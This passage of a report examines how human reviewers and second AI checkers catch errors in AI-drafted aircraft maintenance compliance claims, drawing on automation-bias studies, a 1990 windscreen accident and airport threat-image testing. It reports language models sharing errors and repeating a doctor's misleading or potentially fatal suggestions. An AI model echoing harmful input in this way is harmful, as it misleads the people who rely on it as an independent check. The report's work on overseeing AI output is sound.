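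In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had icons for sources, a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

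Participants then rated how accurate the answer seemed on a five-point scale. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, right answers scored 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. Answers with high stated confidence also scored 3.77, and those with low stated confidence 3.62. Stated confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. After correction, perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of indicator.

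This experiment measured impressions of a single answer. Participants didn't have to accept or reject anything or compare it with a source, so the results can't show whether confidence labels help reviewers catch errors.

Interview participants understood the percentages differently, which suggests one reason for doubt. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

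A figure of 85% beside a line in a directive status list would be just as ambiguous. It might refer to the tool's reading of the directive, the match with the log entry or the conclusion, and it would probably not account for a later revision that the tool had never seen. A record of what the tool looked up, such as the date it last searched for a new revision, would be more useful to a signer.

One interviewee wanted the tool to mark the parts of an answer that needed checking. In an earlier study cited by Warren and colleagues, such highlighting reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers, as the CSIRO passages did.

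### Withheld answers

A tool can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low and leave the decision to the reviewer. When developers evaluate such tools, they often assume that people will then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

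Each clinician read nine written cases adapted from real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none, and each condition had its own treatment. Clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's score for every condition, while 134 saw a version that withheld scores likely to mislead them and included a message that the model was deferring to them.

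The table covers only the conditions that the AI got mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the condition but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did without AI, and about as many as when they saw the misleading scores. The researchers tested each AI arrangement against the cases without AI, but not the two against each other, so the partial recovery in accuracy from 50% to 55% is less certain than it looks. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may partly explain the worse results with AI.

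This was close to a best case for withholding. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and included a few correct ones to make the selection less perfect. A real tool has to estimate when it is wrong, so it would miss some of its errors, and reviewers would still see those wrong answers.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a withheld score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher than without AI. Among those who had, it was 2 points higher. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

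A directive status list could mislead in the same way. Suppose a tool gives findings for 38 directives and, as a precaution, leaves three blank for the signer to assess. The signer may read the blanks as "nothing due" and make an omission error. The software could list the three as open items and prevent release until someone has dealt with them. That may not be enough, because the clinicians also had to rate the likelihood of every condition, including those with withheld scores. The software could also require the signer to enter each directive's current revision and the log entry that shows compliance, which they would have to look up.

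### Showing only certified text

Passage retrieval removes the AI's verdict from the evidence. In aircraft maintenance, a search tool can also keep all AI-written text out of the procedure. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes such a tool for maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO). Technicians must work from the certified manual, even if an AI's paraphrase has the same meaning. A manual can be tens of thousands of pages long, and according to field reports, technicians spend up to 30% of their work time searching.

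The system works in four steps:

1. The technician types a question in everyday words, such as "landing gear is not retracting properly".
2. The software compares the question with the titles and chapter headings of the manual's tasks and picks 50 candidates. It ignores the text of the procedures, which changes more often than the titles.
3. A language model puts the candidates in order of relevance. It sees only their titles, headings and identification numbers, and its output is a list of positions, such as 3, 15, 7. If the output isn't a valid list, the software keeps the original order.
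4. The technician previews the top tasks and opens the chosen one in the manufacturer's own viewer.

The language model therefore cannot add a made-up step, as the model in the Cessna manual tool did. Jo's system could also return the wrong task, but the technician would then see a real procedure under its own title.

The technician needs to be more careful with the preview, because another AI model transcribes the manual's pages for it. In tests on 40 manuals, that model got about 1.9% of characters wrong. A one-character error could change a torque value, so the technician still has to work from the official viewer.

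Ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline, with one to ten years' experience, tested the system. Jo gave them the official titles of ten maintenance tasks and asked them to search for each in their own words, once in English and once in Korean. The right task was among the first ten results in 179 of 197 searches (90.9%). The success rate was higher in English (95.9%) than in Korean (86.0%), partly because many parts have no standard Korean term.

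Searches took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that their usual method took a little over six minutes, and had taken about 15 when they were new to the job. These estimates came from memory, and the test used a mock viewer away from the hangar, so the time saved in practice is uncertain.

Some failures came from workplace shorthand, as when a technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove" and did not find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". In a separate test with 49,643 machine-written queries, the system also confused tasks that had nearly identical titles but different steps. If a manual lists both "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal", a technician in a hurry could open the wrong one.

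The study measured whether technicians could find the right task, not whether they could detect a false claim. They knew the task's official title from the start, so they could recognise the right result, and nothing they read was deliberately wrong. A signer checking an AI's draft, however, may not know which procedure should apply, and has already seen the one the AI suggested. The fast search makes it easier to open the certified procedure and compare it with the draft, but the technicians' 90.9% success rate does not measure how many wrong drafts signers would then reject.

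## Should the reviewer judge first, and does a second check help?

A signer who reads the AI's draft before opening the directive already has an answer in mind. The signer could instead work out the answer before reading the draft, or a second person or program could check the claim. Both arrangements take time, and neither helps much if the two judgements share a mistake.

### Four ways to divide the work

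In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) models four ways for people and an AI to share a safety analysis. The running example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home, and the task is to list everything about it that could cause harm.

1. The AI drafts the list, and a person reviews it.
2. People and the AI make separate lists without seeing each other's, and a lead analyst merges them.
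3. People do all the safety reasoning, and the AI only formats documents, fills in templates and cross-references standards.
4. A person makes a list, and the AI then looks for gaps in it.

Siddique's main worry is that reading an AI's draft narrows what a reviewer thinks of, so that hazards missing from the draft become harder to find. The paper calls this the "competence shadow". It gives a formula for each arrangement, which predicts the share of real hazards that ends up on the final list. In simplified notation, the formulas use these symbols:

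| Symbol | Meaning | Siddique's value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of hazards that a person finds working alone | 0.85 |
| a | Share of hazards that the AI finds | 0.65 |
| k | Number of people | 1 or 3 |
| s | Share of their own hazard-finding ability that reviewers keep after reading the AI's draft | 0.168 |
| t | Time allowed, as a share of the normal time | 0.6 |
| r | How strongly the misses of people and AI are correlated | 0.3 |
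| b | Chance of a blind spot that everyone shares | 0.4 |
| e | Chance that some safety reasoning slips into the AI's auxiliary tasks | 0.03 |
| d | Share of hazards that such a slip affects | 0.5 |
| v | How far the person's list restricts the AI's search, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely) | 0.3 |
| y | Share of the AI's new findings that the person accepts | 0.7 |

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found | Result |
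|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, one person reviews | a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × t × h)ᵏ] | 68% |
| Three people and the AI work separately | 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a) | 88% |
| AI does auxiliary tasks only | h × (1 − e × d) | 84% |
| One person works first, then the AI | h + (1 − h) × y × (1 − v) × a | 90% |

Suppose the robot has 100 hazards and the AI's draft lists 65 of them. A person working alone would find about 30 of the other 35, but Siddique assumes that reading the draft reduces this in three ways. The AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of (leaving 0.8 of the person's ability). The reviewer spends 70% of the effort on verifying the AI's items (leaving 0.3 for the search). The reviewer also drops some findings because the AI didn't mention them (keeping 0.7). Multiplying these factors gives 0.168. Managers who have seen how fast the AI works also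 cut the review time by 40%, which leaves about 0.1. The reviewer therefore adds three hazards instead of 30, and the final list has 68, compared with the 85 the person would have found alone.

When the person works first, the list starts with 85 hazards. The AI could find about ten of the remaining 15, but the person's list restricts its search, and the person rejects some of its suggestions. The AI therefore adds only about five, for a total of about 90.

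### How much weight the model can bear

Siddique calls the values illustrative and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The conclusion that an AI draft makes the analysis worse depends heavily on them. With h at 0.85 and a at 0.65, the AI-first arrangement does worse than a person alone only if the reviewer keeps less than 67% of the ability to find what the AI missed, and under Siddique's values the reviewer keeps 10%.

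In Skitka's flying experiment, students with the automated aid noticed about 61% as many of the unannounced events as students without it. Using that figure in Siddique's formula would give 83%, only slightly below the person alone. The comparison is rough, because watching gauges is very different from thinking up hazards, but it suggests that a loss of 17 points may be far too pessimistic.

The comparison is also uneven because the 88% for separate work assumes three people, while the AI-first result assumes one. Three reviewers would raise the AI-first result to 73%. With one person, the formula for separate work gives 84%, which can't be right because the merged list includes everything the person found alone, so it must be at least 85%. The error arises because the assumed blind spots are too large to be consistent with the other values.

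Time matters even more. Siddique writes that time pressure also affects the person who works first, but the formula for that arrangement omits it. If the same 40% cut is applied, a reviewer who works first would find 67% of the hazards, about the same as one who reviews the AI's draft. An organisation that tells its staff to judge first but gives them less time may gain nothing.

Siddique also calculates what share of hazards the AI must find for its draft to do no harm. The paper states 74%, but its formula gives 84% with the values above. A team that relied on the stated figure could adopt an AI that finds 74% of hazards and end up with about 76% of them on its list.

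The model measures only how many real problems people find. By definition, the AI's list contains no false items, so the model cannot represent a wrong inspection interval or a reviewer who accepts one. The model is therefore more relevant to omission errors, such as the missing propeller directive, than to commission errors, for which experiments are a better guide.

### Experiments on judging first

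Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first wrote down its own answers using ordinary references such as Google and medical databases, then pasted them into the AI, which gave its own opinion and compared the two.

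| | AI from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Would use the tool in their daily job | 96% | 95% |

Neither the three-point difference in scores nor the 57-second difference in time was statistically significant. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the doctors who answered first took 92 seconds longer, and that difference was significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the doctors who had the AI from the start scored about nine points higher.

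This is weaker evidence against judging first than it looks, because the AI in the trial was usually right. It scored 87% or 90% by itself (the paper gives both figures), while the doctors' own first answers scored 75%. When the adviser is better than the person, keeping one's own answer tends to lower the score. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether defendants were guilty and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when it came first. The participants were not legal professionals, and they could not look up a verdict on an invented defendant as easily as a reviewer can look up an inspection interval,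 but the study did test the effect of order.

People can still follow bad advice after committing to an answer. The pathologists and army cadets in the earlier experiments also answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, and some then switched to a wrong answer.

Long use of a tool may also affect the judgments people make before they consult it. In the third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for images with 60% dark cells. People with the AI misclassified about a third of those images, while people working unaided misclassified 4%. After losing access to the AI, people who had used it without any warning still misclassified 24% of similar images. Similarly, a signer who has accepted 600-hour intervals from a tool for a year might write down "600 hours" without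 its help.

In that experiment, warning people about AI errors lowered their error rate only slightly while the AI was present, to 32% from 35% for people who weren't warned. After the AI was gone, the rates were 15% and 24%. The warning seems to have done more to stop people from learning the AI's mistake than to stop them from following it.

For many compliance claims, judging first would add little work to a proper check. In the wing-fitting example, the signer would receive the aircraft's serial number, its hours and the subject of the directive, but not the draft. The signer would find the current revision, read the log entry, and write "500-hour interval, due at 4,620". The software would show the draft's 4,720 only after that. The signer does the same lookups as before in a different order, and has nothing to write down if they skip them. A disagreement is also easier to settle than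 in medicine, because the signer can reopen the directive and see which number is right.

Judging first adds time when the task is open-ended. Listing the hazards of a new aircraft system from scratch could take weeks, while reviewing an AI's list might take days. Judging first probably also helps most on these tasks, since a reviewer given a finished list has little reason to think about what it leaves out. Siddique's model is a guess at the size of that benefit, which no experiment has measured.

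### Prompts that force people to think

Software can also make it harder for reviewers to accept an AI's answer automatically. Researchers call these designs "cognitive forcing functions". The software may ask for the reviewer's own answer first, delay the AI's recommendation, or require a reason for accepting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

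In an often-cited experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating and cumbersome. In a hangar, signers who resent a prompt may learn the quickest way past it. Answering first need not be unpopular, though. In the diagnosis trial, 98% of the doctors who had to answer first said they enjoyed working with the tool, although they were volunteers in a paid one-hour session.

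The benefit doesn't appear in every study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The same paper notes that most of the successful tests involved one-off decisions, which differ from reviewing a list of 200 claims.

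The results may be mixed partly because some prompts tell people to think without giving them anything that helps them check the answer. Across five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Asking a psychiatrist why the AI might be wrong about a patient's future doesn't make that future easier to predict. A question about the current revision number has a definite answer, which the signer can find only by looking it up. A text box that asks "Have you considered whether this is correct?" would be much closer to the "Verify" reminder that made no difference in Skitka's experiment.

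### The British Airways windscreen

Aviation has long used second checks on the maintenance work itself. European rules for maintenance organisations require a method for catching errors after any critical maintenance task, one where a mistake could directly endanger the flight. The usual method is an independent inspection by a qualified person who did not do the work. American airline rules forbid mechanics to perform a required inspection on their own work.

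An accident on 10 June 1990 shows what such an inspection can catch. British Airways flight 5390 from Birmingham to Malaga was climbing through 17,300 feet when the captain's windscreen blew out and the escaping air forced him halfway out of the aircraft. Cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot landed at Southampton. The captain survived with broken bones and frostbite.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the accident to the windscreen's bolts. According to its *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), 84 of the 90 bolts were about 0.026 inches too thin, and the other six were 0.1 inches too short. A shift maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen between about three and five the previous morning, some 27 hours before the flight, and had signed for his own work.

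He took one of the old bolts to the store to find others like it, rather than looking up the type in the parts catalogue. The old bolts were also the wrong type, slightly too short, although they had held the previous windscreen for four years. The stores supervisor told him which type the windscreen needed but didn't insist, and he decided to match the old bolts. The store had only four or five of those, so he drove to an unstaffed store on the other side of the airfield. There he compared bolts by eye in poor light, without the reading glasses he sometimes used. The ones he picked had the same thread pitch as the old ones but were thinner.

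At the time, British rules required a duplicate inspection of control systems and of "vital points", where a single assembly mistake could cause a catastrophe. The Civil Aviation Authority did not apply the term to parts with many fasteners, and aircraft of this size and age were exempt from the requirement to define vital points. The windscreen had far more bolts than it needed to resist the cabin pressure, because most were there to stop leaks. The extra bolts could have compensated for one bad bolt, but a single wrong choice at the store put the same fault in 84 of the 90.

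The AAIB concluded that an independent final inspection would very probably have detected the error. The heads of the thin bolts were noticeably smaller and sat too deep in their holes, and the other windscreen's correct bolts were beside them for comparison. The manager missed this because he was leaning across the nose of the aircraft from a badly placed platform, with his hand covering the bolt he was tightening. Someone who came later just to inspect the bolts would have had a better view. After the accident, British Airways checked the bolt heads on its other One-Elevens by eye and found no more thin ones.

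Other kinds of second check would have failed. The log entry said that the windscreen had been replaced but did not mention the bolts, so neither a person nor software checking the records could have found anything wrong. A colleague who asked the manager which bolts he had used would have got a wrong answer, because he believed he had fitted the same type as he had removed. Repeating the manager's own comparison of the new bolts with the old ones would not have helped either, because the old bolts were themselves too short.

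Short bolts are also hard to see once they are fitted. When British Airways first suspected that bolts were the wrong length, it had mechanics remove every fourth bolt from the windscreens of its One-Elevens. Two aircraft had 41 short bolts between them. Another airline checked its four One-Elevens and found 107 short bolts on two of them. A second inspector who looked only at the bolt heads would have caught the fault that caused the accident but missed the short bolts.

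The airline also had managers at Birmingham sample work every month, and its auditors and the regulator both visited. The AAIB found that none of them had directly watched how shift managers worked, and that the managers who sampled the work were directly responsible for managing it. Having several checks didn't help much when they all relied on the same paperwork and performance figures.

This evidence is limited because nobody inspected the windscreen, so the AAIB's "high probability" is an expert judgement about an inspection that didn't happen. An inspector at the end of the same night shift might also have been tired. Still, the inspector could have examined the windscreen itself, an advantage that no second reader of the log had.

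### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 compliance claims and 20 of them are wrong. A first reviewer catches 80% of the wrong claims, which leaves four. If a second reviewer is equally good and their misses are independent of the first reviewer's, they catch 80% of those four, leaving 0.8 wrong claims on average.

In general:

- errors remaining = wrong claims × share the first check misses × share of those that the second check also misses

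If two reviewers each miss 20% of 20 wrong claims, and their misses are independent, 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 wrong claims remain on average. But errors that one reviewer misses are usually harder to spot than average, and the next reviewer tends to miss them too. If the second reviewer catches only 40% of what the first missed, 20 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4 wrong claims remain, three times as many.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Errors the second reviewer finds | Errors remaining |
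|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent misses) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 40% (partly shared misses) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0% (identical misses) | 0 | 4 |

Testing the reviewers separately would not reveal the difference. In the middle row, the second reviewer working alone can still catch 80% of the 20 errors, with 14.4 coming from the 16 that the first reviewer caught and 1.6 from the four that the first missed. An organisation that knew only the two 80% scores could easily assume that 0.8 errors remain. To find out how many actually remain, it has to measure how often both reviewers miss the same error.

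A less accurate reviewer may therefore be the better second check. Someone who catches only 60% of errors, but misses them independently of the first reviewer, would leave 1.6 wrong claims, compared with 2.4 for the more accurate reviewer who tends to miss the same errors as the first.

Two reviewers of a compliance claim are most likely to miss the same error when they check the same source. If both open the link in the draft, both will see the 600-hour revision. If the second reviewer instead searches the authority's database, the chance of catching the error no longer depends on what the first reviewer saw. Shared sources probably also explain some of the disappointing results for teams. Unlike an aircraft inspector, who examines the aircraft itself, the pairs in Skitka's experiment shared the same aid.

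### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could check the first one's claims cheaply and without getting tired. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) as reviewers of assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

The safety case for an air traffic control system can be more than 500 pages long and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues cite Tim Kelly's warning that reviewers of such large cases may comment on the presentation instead of the argument. To help reviewers, Yu's team wrote formal rules for what a reviewer should look for and included them in the models' instructions.

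The models found and described some real weaknesses, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. They also invented some problems and made comments too general to help the people who had written the case. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the models' reviews. Newer models would probably do better, but the bigger obstacle to using these results in the two-check arithmetic is that the scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, rather than the share of known errors that a model caught. The scores also don't show whether the models missed the same things as a human reviewer, or as the AI that might have drafted the case.

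Other research suggests that language models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree about a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. A second model from another supplier is therefore likely to be a better check than a second copy of the first, but still not an independent one.

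Running the same model again is an even weaker check. Repetition can remove mistakes the model makes occasionally, but not those it makes every time. The drone assistant, for example, assigned risk categories that were consistent but sometimes wrong.

A second AI can also copy the conclusion it is supposed to check. In their diagnosis trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but they noticed signs that its analysis followed what the doctor had written.

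Several of the same researchers then studied the effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with a doctor's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the reasoning came from an expert, the share of answers with at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

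When the researchers attached misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro at its strongest setting had no drop. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the doctor's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

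This is evidence about the "reverse anchoring" in Siddique's fourth arrangement, where the AI looks for gaps in a person's list. Siddique assumes that the person's work restricts the AI's search by 30%. Lopez and colleagues measured something slightly different, but their results suggest that no single number would fit all models.

Telling the model that the doctor was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning in the three models tested. A more reliable precaution is to keep the conclusion from the second AI. The software can give it the aircraft's records, have it search the authority's database, and ask when the next inspection is due, rather than asking whether 4,720 hours is correct. The software then compares the two numbers, and a person looks into any disagreement.

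The two AIs may agree and still be wrong. If both search the same out-of-date library, both will answer 4,720, and the signer would have even less reason to check. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, similarly warns that a plausible second opinion may move a doctor's decision in the wrong direction. It is safer to use a second AI to find claims that need a person's attention than to justify skipping the others.

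### Which claims justify the cost

Checking 1,000 claims at six minutes each takes 100 hours. In that time, the first reviewer finds 16 errors, or about one every six hours. A second reviewer who checks every claim again finds one error every 31 hours if their misses are independent of the first reviewer's, and one every 62 hours if they catch only 40% of what the first reviewer missed. Few organisations would pay for a second check of every claim at that rate.

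The AAIB's recommendations after the windscreen accident suggest one way to choose. The AAIB asked the regulator to reconsider letting engineers certify their own safety-critical work when nobody tests the result before release. A mechanic can test a new cabin light by switching it on, and a log entry that names the wrong bulb does little harm. But nobody pressurised the One-Eleven's cabin to test the windscreen before the aircraft carried passengers. A wrong statement about the life of a landing gear part is similar, because the part will work normally until it fails.

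If 100 of the 1,000 claims concern faults that could endanger the aircraft and that no later test would reveal, checking those claims a second time takes ten hours. The second reviewer should spend some of that time inspecting the aircraft, since a record can't show whether the mechanic fitted the right bolts. The organisation could also give a second check to claims about aircraft types that the tool has rarely handled, where the first reviewer is also likely to have less experience.

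To catch directives the tool has omitted, a reviewer can list the applicable ones before seeing the tool's list. The reviewer needs only one list per aircraft, however many claims the tool has drafted. If the engine or propeller was recently changed, making that list is probably a better use of two hours than checking another 20 claims.

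## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are checking?

Most organisations can easily count the claims their reviewers signed, the share they accepted and the errors they reported. None of these figures shows whether anyone opened a source document. A very good tool and an inattentive reviewer can leave the same record, as in this invented example of reviewers who each handle 1,000 claims and never reject a right one:

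| | Ordinary tool, careful reviewer | Better tool, careful reviewer | Ordinary tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in the draft | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Share of wrong claims caught | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Errors reported | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Claims accepted | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Wrong claims accepted | 4 | 1 | 16 |

The organisation sees only the reported errors and the acceptance rate, which are identical in the last two columns. If reports fell from 16 to 4 over a year, managers might conclude that the software had improved when their reviewers had stopped checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives the general formula. With *V* outputs, an error rate of *p* and a detection rate of *d*, the organisation sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*).

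A signature is even weaker evidence that a reviewer has checked a claim. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who rejects low-scoring job applicants with a click. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the decision as solely automated. Data protection law covers decisions about people rather than aircraft, but a click on a compliance claim is equally poor evidence of a check.

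### What the software can log

Review software can record which documents a reviewer opened. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which some AI-drafted briefs contained wrong figures. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. In all 16 reviews where they let one through, they had never looked at such a line. The test doesn't cover how people search when errors are rare, but it suggests that a log should show whether the reviewer reached the document that could expose the error. In the wing-fitting example, a reviewer who opened only the superseded revision would still have a perfect record of opened sources. Reviewers can also open a file without reading it.

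Time per claim is better for ruling out a check than for confirming one. Nobody can search an authority's database and read a log entry in nine seconds, but six minutes on the screen might include an unrelated phone call. Professionals do seem to check less thoroughly when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after some promotions. With less time, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. If proper checks would take more hours than the roster provides, as with the 200 claims in one shift, some claims are going unchecked, however diligent the reviewers are.

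The share of claims that reviewers change can overstate or understate how much they check. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that doctors corrected details such as drug doses, but also turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved text between headings. A signer could reword every line, and so have a very high change rate, without checking anything. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the rate.

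*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, proposes comparing the reviewer's override rate with the AI tool's measured error rate. If the tool gets 2% of claims wrong, fewer than one in 50 lists of 200 claims will have no errors. A reviewer who has gone through several such lists without correcting anything has almost certainly missed something. If the tool gets only 0.1% wrong, about four lists in five will have no errors, and an empty correction log would be normal. To tell these cases apart, the organisation needs its own estimate of the tool's error rate, which it can't get from the same reviewer's corrections.

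Recorded disagreements are harder to fake if they include specifics. "Interval incorrect" could be a guess, but a colleague can look up "current revision requires 500 hours, draft has 600". In *Human review*, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them. Someone can then grade a sample of these reasons against the source documents. But reviewers can copy stock phrases or ask an AI to write the reasons, and if a reviewer rejects four claims out of 200, even excellent reasons for those rejections don't show whether the reviewer checked the other 196.

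### Re-checking a random sample

To learn about accepted claims, an organisation needs a second person to recheck a random sample of them without seeing the first reviewer's notes. The first reviewer shouldn't know in advance which claims are in the sample. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies, which would record the defects in randomly selected AI outputs, how severe each defect was, what human review the output had received, and whether the defect was found during review, afterwards or only in use. A maintenance organisation could keep the same record, although few late discoveries may only mean that nobody looked for defects after review.

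Wrong claims are usually too rare for a small sample to reveal much about a reviewer. Suppose a colleague re-checks 100 accepted claims from each reviewer who used the ordinary tool in the table. At six minutes a claim, this takes ten hours per reviewer. The careful reviewer's sample would contain no errors about 65% of the time. The inattentive reviewer let through four times as many errors, but that reviewer's sample would still contain none about 18% of the time.

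According to *Counting the Bandages*, an organisation needs about 3/*q* checks, all finding nothing wrong, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q*. For an error rate below 1%, that is 300 claims, or 30 hours' work.

Natural errors are also a poor test of individual reviewers because few reviewers see the same one. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes, which found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. That result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%.

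An organisation can get more data by seeding errors, which means placing known mistakes among the claims and counting how many its reviewers catch. *Human review* suggests a version of this as an optional test of whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. It calls the test "mystery shopping" and uses deliberately misleading information.

### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have tested security screeners this way for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA was introducing software that randomly displayed fake images of guns and other threats during baggage screening and recorded the screeners' responses. The method is called threat image projection. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether the image was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image.

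In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many test images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. About 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups. Where a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A hangar that gives each signer 20 seeded errors a year therefore can't fairly rank its signers.

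The scores also predicted performance with real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry actual weapons and other prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. A screener whose score on projected images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. However, screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a screener who scored 90% would not necessarily find 90% of real threats.

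Scores rose over the four years, and by the end so many screeners were near the maximum that the test had become less useful for comparing them. They may have become more skilled or may have come to recognise the images, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

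Seeded compliance claims could have the same weakness if, for example, their intervals were always round numbers. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of representative items, and a maintenance organisation could build one from mistakes its tool has made.

### Running a seeded-error test on maintenance records

A false log entry seeded to test reviewers could stay with an aircraft for years, whereas the false gun shown to airport screeners disappears from the screen. The US regulation quoted in *Opinion and Order*, an appeal decision by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also forbids anyone to make an intentionally false entry in a required maintenance record, or to cause one to be made. FAA (2024) proposed new rules on false statements, and ARSA, the American association of repair stations, objected that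 one section would let the FAA act against people who make incorrect entries unknowingly. A signer who copied a seeded interval into a live record might fall under such a rule.

The test should therefore use copies. The procedure below adapts the airport method to records review and is a suggestion, not an official standard.

1. **Choose the errors.** A coordinator outside the review team collects realistic mistakes, such as a superseded revision, a wrong interval, a missing signature and an omitted directive. A second expert confirms that each is wrong and identifies the document that exposes it.
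2. **Copy the records.** The coordinator copies a completed work package into a separate system with the usual review screens. This system can't write to the live records or produce a release certificate.
3. **Plant and list the errors.** The coordinator keeps a restricted list with each false entry's identifier, its original wording and its location.
4. **Tell reviewers about the programme.** They know that some packages are tests, but not which. This works best for staff who review records at a desk, because a signer in the hangar knows which aircraft are there.
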